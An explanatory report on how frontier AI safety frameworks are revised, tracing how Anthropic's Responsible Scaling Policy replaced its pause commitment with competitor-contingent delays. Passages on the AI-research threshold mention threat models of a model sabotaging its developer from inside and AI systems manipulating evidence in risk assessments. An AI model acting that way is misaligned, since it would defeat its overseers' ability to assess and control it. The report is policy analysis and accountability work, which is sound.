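# How AI safety standards are revised, and when revision weakens accountability

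## What AI safety frameworks are and how they change

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which abilities of its models it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. The frameworks address large dangers: help with making biological or chemical weapons, attacks on the computer systems behind critical infrastructure, and AI that takes over AI research. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework ("frontier" is the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The companies wrote these documents themselves, began publishing them voluntarily, and have kept rewriting them. Rules in the European Union and California now refer to the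 frameworks, so the wording in force on a given day matters much more than it used to.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks start from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protection or a halt once a model reaches them. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide.

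Developers run evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities, to find out whether it has reached a threshold. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will look weaker than it is, so several developers commit to testing a version that rarely refuses, with the extra software a determined attacker would add. As a model nears the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who has them can run the model and undo its refusals. Others control how the model is used, through refusal training, monitoring and limits on access. A framework usually also includes rules for what the developer must do if the safeguards are not ready, such as delaying the release or stopping training, and for who decides, who checks, and who may change the document.

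In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. All twelve had safeguards on deployment, some arrangement for accountability and a passage on updating the document. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. These counts cover only whether a framework contains such a passage, not how strong the commitment is. For example, the eight include both Microsoft, which wrote that it "will pause" over a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, and NVIDIA, which wrote of "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

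### If-then commitments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments" a key part of the frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if that takes more time. In his main example, a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

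Conditional commitments are attractive partly for political reasons. Someone who expects a capability next year and someone who expects it never to appear can both sign one, because its demanding requirements apply only if the capability appears.

Applying the sentence is harder. Ideally, a test would compare novices who use the model to make a weapon with a control group, but nobody can run that test. Developers mostly use simpler tests, such as questions about biology, that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore recommends a buffer, meaning that developers act when the tests suggest that the threshold is near. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by an industry body whose members include Anthropic,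 Google and OpenAI, describes a further threshold for the risk that remains with safeguards in place, which must be low enough to deploy the model or continue training it. A developer can therefore change its obligations by editing the capability, the test, the buffer, the safeguards or the level of remaining risk it accepts, without changing the rest of the sentence.

### From three frameworks to twelve

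METR introduced the concept of AI safety frameworks in 2023. That autumn, the British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit it was hosting on 1 and 2 November (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023, OpenAI a "Beta" on 18 December, and Google DeepMind its own on 17 May 2024.

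Days later, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. The companies also promised to disclose any changes to their approaches and give their reasons.

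Four more companies signed later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks. The publication dates show that the deadline mattered. Naver and Magic published in the summer of 2024, while Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA published between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the French summit.

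### Accountability and the text in force

Much of what the frameworks call accountability is internal, such as an officer responsible for the policy, a way for employees to raise concerns, or a report to the board. For a company to be accountable to the public, someone outside it must be able to compare its conduct with its stated standards, demand an explanation where the two differ, and impose a consequence if the explanation is poor. A regulator may be able to do all three, while a journalist or customer can do some of them.

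The voluntary commitments do badly by that measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates them as failing on accountability because the companies report on themselves and nobody outside verifies the reports. Its example is from mid-2024, when OpenAI dissolved its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than people. Senior safety researchers left, and no accountability mechanism was triggered. Legal duties have since added some of the missing consequences, but a law that refers to a company's framework still needs a definite text to refer to.

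In the February 2025 version of its framework, Microsoft committed to discussing every six months how the framework might need to improve. The February 2026 version changed the interval to "at least every twelve months". If Microsoft went nine months without a discussion, it would break the earlier commitment but not the later one. An outsider who had only the newer version would see no reason to question the gap. Zhu makes the general point that an auditor who works from the current text alone accepts every unnoticed change as part of the baseline. Using the wrong version can also be unfair to a developer, as when someone judges a 2025 decision by a stricter commitment that the developer made only in 2026.

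### Why developers revise

Developers still have good reasons to revise their frameworks, and tests become outdated fastest. Magic, a developer of coding models, tied its plans to a score of 50% on a programming benchmark. Within three weeks of publishing the policy in July 2024, it had replaced the comparison scores behind that figure with those of newer models. Threat models, which describe how a model could lead to catastrophe, also improve. In June 2026, Anthropic revised a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in a companion document, saying the new version better fit the threat model. Some thresholds were rough from the start. OpenAI called those in its first framework "speculative", and Google DeepMind's first framework listed dangerous capability levels without settling which safeguards applied to each.

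Companies also revise their frameworks when laws change, and this ordinary reason can still produce a weaker commitment. Microsoft said it lengthened the interval between assessments from six months to twelve to align with regulatory obligations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for an assessment at least every twelve months. If that was the obligation Microsoft had in mind, the company loosened its voluntary commitment to match a less demanding legal minimum.

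Developers also revise their frameworks in response to competitors, which is more contentious. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to set how much risk is tolerable. A developer can keep to the standard of a particular date, which is clear but may put it at a disadvantage if others proceed with fewer safeguards. Or it can consider only how much risk its model adds to the risk that already exists. This second baseline changes as the field does, and the Forum concedes that it may let risk rise gradually, which it calls "risk creep".

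Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made the general case for revision, arguing that developers should treat risk management as they treat their products, by releasing something early, finding out what breaks and improving it. He argued that risk management as mature as the nuclear industry's could take decades, and that the realistic alternative to a rough commitment was to hold off on managing the risk at all. He suggested that critics look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

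In a December 2024 article, he complained that there had been few revisions. Eighteen of the nineteen revisions from one labelled version to the next that Zhu lists came after that article, so the complaint no longer holds. But the case for iteration works only if outsiders can tell whether a revision fixes a framework or weakens it, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some developers had made commitments weaker or less specific without clear justification.

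### What a revision does to a commitment

A correction fixes an error without changing any duty. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced a file to fix the spelling of a contributor's surname. A clarification makes a duty easier to understand without changing it, as when Meta renamed "internal deployment" to "closed deployment" in a list of release types. A strengthening requires more of the developer, and a weakening requires less. A removal drops a commitment and leaves no counterpart in the new text. A relocation keeps the commitment only in another document or in a section of recommendations.

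Developers and critics will disagree about where clarification ends and weakening begins. To separate the two, Zhu defines a revision as material if it changes a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, the actor responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence. The strongest obligations use "must" and "will", followed by "aim to" and "may", and then "encourage". A list that follows "including" defines the scope of a duty, so dropping an item from it is material, while a list that follows "for example" only illustrates. When a commitment becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu classes it as weakened, a debatable rule that makes weakening look somewhat more common.

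Without the companion documents, it is easy to confuse a commitment that was removed with one that was moved elsewhere. In version 3.0 of its policy, of February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also took its plans for security audits out of the policy, but a separate compliance document contains a less detailed counterpart. The old passage listed independent validation of the risk assessment, audits of a sample of controls, and tests by recognised outside experts. Under the new one, security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", with methods that include penetration tests and vendor checks.

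### What developers publish about a revision

A developer's own description of what it changed is its revision account. Zhu sorts the accounts of the nineteen revisions into four kinds.

| Revision account | What the developer publishes | What a reader can learn | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | The document with every change of text marked | Every edit, but not which edits matter or in which direction they go | 5 (all Anthropic) |
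| Itemised changelog | A list of individual changes | Whatever the developer listed, at the level of detail it chose | 6 |
| Prose announcement | A post, press release or passage describing the revision | The main themes and often the reasons; single commitments only sometimes | 4 |
| Nothing | No account | Only what a comparison of the two files reveals | 4 (all xAI) |

A redline is the most complete of these, but readers may still have to work out which changes are material and whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment. Anthropic's redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 has fifteen marked passages. By Zhu's reading, six are editorial and the other nine make up five material changes. For two of those five, Anthropic nowhere stated whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A changelog can also be vague. In its changelog, Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" the cadence of its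 reviews, but not that the interval had doubled. Prose is sometimes more specific. Naver announced in 2026 that it was replacing a single performance-based criterion with separate criteria for context, use case and impact. A material change that the account does not identify at all is a silent change, whatever the reason for the omission.

### Version numbers, dates and replaced files

An outsider needs a label, a date and a reliable copy to establish which version of a framework was in force. Anthropic numbers its versions and had reached 3.4 by July 2026, while xAI's are best told apart by date. Titles can also change, as when Meta followed its 2025 Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in 2026.

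The date on a framework's cover may not be its effective date, the day the text starts to bind the company. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, so that outsiders could read a new rule before the company decided anything under it. Microsoft's first framework was looser. It said the company would publish updates when it adopted them, "where appropriate", so Microsoft could make a decision under a text that outsiders had not seen.

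Two people can cite the same version of a framework and have read different commitments, because developers sometimes change the file without relabelling it. Zhu found nine cases in which a changed file kept its old version number or web address. Most were trivial repairs to fonts, links and punctuation. The exception was version 1.1 of Meta's framework, first published on 3 February 2025. By late March, Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covered, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most advanced ones. Meta had also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" as the trigger for its commitment to withhold a model from release.

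The remedy, a dated record of changes, takes little effort. After Google DeepMind corrected a link in version 2.0 of its framework, it added a page to the file noting the correction and its date. The UK government page for the Seoul commitments has a dated log with an entry for 7 February 2025, when the government added further signatories. Outsiders can also protect themselves by keeping copies and computing a hash of each one, a short string that changes if the file's contents change. Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, and could not retrieve three earlier versions of Anthropic's compliance document.

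## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023 and had released nine versions of it by July 2026. In 2023 its central commitment was to pause whenever the company's safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026 the commitment has been to delay work only in certain situations, which depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic gave reasons for most of the changes, and several of those reasons are good.

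### Version 1.0 and the promise to pause

Anthropic based the structure of version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on biosafety levels, the graded rules that laboratories follow for handling dangerous pathogens. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter procedures for more dangerous models. ASL-2 applied to the models available at the time. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and skills make chemical or biological weapons.

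In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the procedures for the relevant level. Scaling means making models more capable, chiefly through more training. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy and describes the company's protocols as ones it was "unilaterally adopting". The commitment therefore applied regardless of what competitors did.

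The promise was incomplete from the start because some of the procedures it covered did not exist yet. Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it". When it announced the policy, it had not written the ASL-4 measures, but it committed to writing them before it reached ASL-3. If it kept that commitment, it would always know the next set of requirements before it needed them.

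### Version 2.0: fewer numbers

In October 2024, Anthropic reorganised the policy around capability thresholds and the safeguards each one required. The term ASL had referred to both a class of model and a set of safeguards, and now referred only to the safeguards. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, and it began writing internal reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards.

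Version 2.0 also demoted the threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help. Reaching it would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards under version 1.0, but now prompted only further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it studied the threat, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3.

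Anthropic also removed several numbers from the policy. Version 1.0 had specified using 1% of compute for elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. It had also set a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic measures this buffer in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. A model with six times the effective compute of another performs as well as the weaker model would have if trained with six times the computing power.

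With a sixfold buffer, a model that passes a test would need at least six times as much effective compute to reach the danger threshold, so a developer that tests after every fourfold increase will test again before any model can cross it. Version 2.0 kept a fourfold testing interval but replaced the fixed buffer with informal forecasts of how further training would affect the results. Anthropic argued that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

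Anthropic extended the maximum interval between rounds of comprehensive testing from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often when they would have done better to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

Anthropic published a review of its own compliance alongside the new version. It reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and, in one domain, had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic had also replaced some placeholder tasks without changing the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring a policy change. It judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

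Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that it missed two requirements, and a three-day delay is hardly alarming, but it relaxed both requirements in the same update. A fixed number lets outsiders check whether a test was late without trusting the company's judgement, while it is much harder for them to show that an informal forecast was careless.

### What happened to the pause sentence

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said the company was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The changelog makes the same claim, then lists eleven notable changes. None of them concerns the pause sentence, which Anthropic had replaced.

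The replacement appears in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), and the changelog lists no change to it in the two smaller updates after 2.0. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve these measures and would then tell the board. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic would choose the one that changed its customers' experience least.

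If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. The company expected this to be rare.

A separate clause, which remained until version 3.0, still required Anthropic to pause training in some cases. Once a model needed the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would not train another of equal or greater capability until the company had met that standard. It would monitor new models during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and stop if one matched the first model's capability.

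Anthropic kept the aim of the core commitment, and deleting a model's weights is a harsher consequence than any in the 2023 wording. But the duty to pause had become narrower. The 2023 promise applied to every safety level and to all of a level's procedures. The later clause named only ASL-3, and Anthropic could resume training once its security was good enough, even if it had not finished the safeguards against misuse. For a model already trained, Anthropic had promised to pause if safeguards were missing, and now it would first try to find a substitute for them. That may well be the more sensible rule, since an isolated network can protect weights as well as a halt can. It is still a material change, and Anthropic presented it as continuity in its changelog.

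A footnote in version 2.2 also contained an exception, so by 2025 Anthropic's commitments already depended partly on what other developers did. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its requirements, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

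### Versions 2.1 and 2.2, spring 2025

In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state with its weapons programme. It also split its threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

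In the same update, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic argued that this commitment added needless complexity because capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

This is reasonable as a point about classification, because a single ladder of levels poorly describes a model that is dangerous in biology but harmless in every other respect. But the old commitment had a deadline, and its replacement only obliges Anthropic to think again. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to write the ASL-4 measures by the time it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It activated those safeguards two months after replacing that commitment, while Version 2.2 of the policy still left the contents of ASL-4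 to "a future update". Anthropic only had to specify the ASL-4 safeguards before it trained or deployed a model that needed them.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic announced only one change, to a footnote about employees who might steal a model's weights. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

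"Sophisticated insiders" are a larger group than the name suggests, because the definition depends on access, not skill. It includes anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The standard no longer covered these people, who were best placed to take the weights, though it still covered employees who neither had access nor could request it.

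Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised the concern that Anthropic had lowered the requirement because it could not otherwise comply. Anthropic explained the change by referring to its threat models. In the biological scenario behind ASL-3, the danger comes from many people using a model without its protections. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's refusals across the board, than from theft. It also thought employees capable of stealing the weights barely affected the risk, because there were few of them. In the AI research scenario, the worry was that a model would sabotage Anthropic from inside, which requires no theft.

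The argument about sabotage is sound, but the biological one is weaker because a single thief could put the weights online, giving many people an unprotected model. Anthropic could reply that few employees would ever do this, but it offered no estimate of the likelihood.

Greenblatt's concern is harder to settle. A company preparing to apply a standard for the first time will look closely at what it requires, and may discover either a real mistake in the standard or that it is about to fail. Either discovery would explain a revision a week before the release. Anthropic gave its reasons for the new scope in the changelog but did not state whether it could have met the old one, which an outsider would need to know. A developer that revises a commitment shortly before it first applies could publish whether it meets the old wording along with the new text.

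### Version 3.0: plans and recommendations

By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to apply its thresholds for AI research. On 10 February it announced that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

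Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares version 3.0 with the requirements in version 2.2. SL4 in the table is the second-highest of the security levels defined by RAND, a research institute.

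| Capability | Required in version 2.2 | Anthropic's plan in version 3.0 | Industry recommendation in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make novel weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, contents not yet written | ASL-3-strength protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | A similar argument covering well-resourced attackers, with security around SL4 |
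| Dramatically accelerating AI research | At least ASL-4 security, which protects against theft by states | Security research projects, central logs of AI development, tests of the model's behaviour, and published reports with outside review | An argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves, with security around SL4 |

The first row hardly changed. Anthropic had already built those safeguards and promised to maintain or improve them. In the other two rows, protection against theft by states changed from a requirement Anthropic set for itself to a recommendation for everyone.

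The new policy also drops the passages on withdrawing a model, deleting its weights and pausing pretraining, along with the promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection. The AI R&D-4 threshold is gone too, although a new threshold covers models with enough access and ability to carry out serious sabotage. The weapons thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons. Zhu's study recorded the removal of the list of capabilities under investigation. That list's only entry was cyber operations, and the new table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks. Some of these commitments may survive elsewhere, since Anthropic now deals with legal requirements in separate documents such as its Frontier Compliance Framework.

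Anthropic also no longer promises advance notice of changes. It used to promise to publish each new version before it took effect, and now promises to do so "prior to or on its effective date".

### What Anthropic added

In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that sets out the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and why it believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. In certain circumstances, it must also submit the report to outside review.

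Version 3.0 sets specific rules for arguments from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, Anthropic must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, must both then approve the report. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make the added risk look small. This promise does more than anything else in version 3.0 to stop comparisons with rivals from hiding a rise in total risk.

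The other addition was a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic will grade its own progress and "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot meet it.

How demanding the goals are depends on how Anthropic words them. One goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security. By 2 April, five weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had reported that it had met this goal. But the goal only required starting the projects, which does not in itself make the model weights safer. To its credit, Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

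Anthropic can also change its safeguards after publishing a Risk Report. It must follow the practices the report describes or report noteworthy departures from them, and it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. Much of the policy now works this way, so an outsider can hold Anthropic to account for failing to disclose or explain something but has far fewer grounds for saying that it had to stop.

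### The competitor-contingent commitments

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay its work. Their force depends on what other developers do, and the appendix sets out three scenarios.

In the first case, Anthropic is in the lead. It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

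The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge, and delay its work until it can do so.

In the third, a competitor has adopted one particular safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to catch up, but does not have to delay anything.

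This list omits the situation that worries people most, in which Anthropic and a careless competitor are both about to build a highly capable model. The first scenario does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because the competitor cannot show that its risks are contained. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay. This is deliberate, because Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would do harm in this case. The evidence requirements also limit this duty, since Anthropic will often lack the "clear" or "strong" evidence that would oblige it to wait if it is unsure what its rivals are doing. It concedes that in many cases it will have to rely on its best judgement.

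The definition of "highly capable" further limits both duties to delay, because for now it refers only to AI research. A model that could help an expert team design a new biological weapon, but could not dramatically accelerate AI research, would trigger neither duty.

Appendix A reverses the default set by the footnote in version 2.2. The footnote kept Anthropic's requirements in place unless a reckless competitor gave it grounds to relax them, while Appendix A requires a delay only if competitors are far behind or demonstrably careful. Version 3.0 describes the earlier policy as reducing risk "without regard to" what other developers did, although the footnote made an exception based on competitors' behavior.

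### The collective-action argument

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post published the same day, beginning with what had worked. The company said the policy had pushed it to build better safeguards, including classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that governments had begun to require them.

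Anthropic then gave three reasons why the old structure could not continue. First, thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it had supported to learn more also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Second, governments had acted slowly, and federal politics in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

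Anthropic argues in the policy against pausing alone, because the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one stops to add safeguards while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that stopped loses its place at the frontier, along with its ability to do safety research there and to influence the others. The world may then be less safe than if that company had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

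The argument is serious, because a company that keeps a promise it expects to do harm is not obviously behaving better than one that withdraws it. Anthropic also considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly dropping a requirement is better for accountability than keeping it in name only.

But the three reasons justify a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. Ambiguous thresholds made it harder to persuade other people, but they were much less of a problem for protecting Anthropic's own models, because the old policy already required the company to treat a model as having any capability it could not rule out. Anthropic had done this with ASL-3. Impossibility is also a stronger objection to SL5 than to SL4, and the recommendations Anthropic declined to adopt for itself include SL4. SL5 was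 relevant because the old policy allowed that its top threshold might need more than ASL-4 security, but Anthropic could have committed to SL4 and left SL5 open.

The claim that a lone pause would do no good also fits awkwardly with Anthropic's own account of its influence. If its first framework encouraged two large competitors to write similar ones, they may notice a retreat as well. Every developer can also argue that the others will continue, that its own share of the risk is small, and that it is more responsible than whoever would replace it. If they all reason that way, none will pause. Solving a collective-action problem usually requires someone to make commitments conditional on cooperation, as Appendix A does. Such commitments work best when the other side knows exactly what will count as cooperation, but the appendix leaves that to Anthropic's judgement.

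### Was a promise broken?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the new version. This is consistent with his 2024 argument for treating a framework like an early release of a product. If the first policy was such a release, replacing a part found not to work is the process he recommended.

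The wording supports the critics on one point, because Anthropic presented the pause as a commitment rather than a provisional idea. It wrote "we commit", drew attention to the commitment when it addressed the British government, and said in 2024 that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the outside specialists Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause. It calls version 3.0 the most significant update to date.

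On the other side, version 2.2 publicly set out how Anthropic could change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose a change, and the board would approve it after consulting the Trust. The footnote had warned that competitors' behaviour might lead Anthropic to lower its requirements. By its own account, Anthropic restructured the policy before it reached the levels whose safeguards it doubted it could provide. Nothing in the published documents shows it training or deploying a model in breach of the pause clause.

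On the public evidence, Anthropic did not breach its commitment but withdrew it, following its own procedure. That answers an accusation of non-compliance, but not the complaint of people who relied on the promise. Someone who joined the company, supported it or argued against regulation because Anthropic had promised to stop was counting on the promise to remain in force until it was needed. The amendment procedure specifies who must approve a change but doesn't limit what they may change. Karnofsky's comparison with product development doesn't fit this case, because a product's early users can switch to the new version and lose nothing, while people who acted on a promise cannot go back and act differently.

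Anthropic could have softened the complaint by being more direct. It has published redlines for version 2.2 and for every update since 3.0, but not for 3.0, by far the largest revision of the period. The changelog entry calls 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite and links to the post. The post explains at length why unilateral requirements had become difficult, but never uses the word "pause". Readers learn that Anthropic has adopted "more realistic unilateral commitments", but they have to compare the two versions of the policy to discover that the duty to stop training is gone.

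### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in the next five months, and two of those revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research. This threshold now matters more than any other because it defines a "highly capable" model. The first two scenarios of Appendix A apply only if a developer has a model that crosses the threshold or will soon have one. The rule that guarantees outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report applies only after Anthropic concludes that one of its own models has crossed the threshold.

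In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had used a similar definition for AI R&D-5 and explained the arithmetic. It estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training run added a factor of 3. These multiply to about 35-fold a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years.

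Readers pointed out that the wording in version 3.0 could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity would not necessarily double progress. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, clarifies that Anthropic meant AI progress and sets two ways to cross the threshold. It is crossed if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI is progressing at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the difference.

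Anthropic published two slightly different accounts of this change. On its website, it wrote that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it took the same general view but added that the rewording involved "some substantive changes". The changelog is more accurate. Outsiders can make their own estimates for the old baseline, which was a fixed period in the past. The new baseline is the progress that would have happened without AI assistance, which nobody can observe, and Anthropic has far more of the relevant information than anyone else.

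Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, made the second route harder to satisfy. Progress must now be double both the rate expected without AI help and the fastest rate previously sustained without it, over at least three generations of models. It must also seem "likely" that the trend would lead to still greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could".

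Suppose the fastest sustained progress before AI tools mattered was ninefold a year. Chips then become scarce, and progress would fall to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Doubling a rate of progress means squaring the yearly factor, because two years at threefold a year make ninefold. AI has therefore doubled the rate, so the threshold can be met under version 3.1. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be double the old record, or 81-fold a year, so ninefold progress falls far short.

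Anthropic described this case in its changelog and explained why it should not count. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that makes better AI, but progress may stay constant if a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out the help from AI. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

That point is reasonable for runaway acceleration but less convincing for the other dangers in the same row of Anthropic's table. The recommendations there also address the risk that AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. This danger depends on how much of the work AI does, and in the example AI does a great deal of it even though overall progress has not accelerated. The first route to the threshold would apply only once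 models could replace the entire research staff.

Some of the remaining changes strengthened the policy and others weakened it. In version 3.2, of April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the reviewers.

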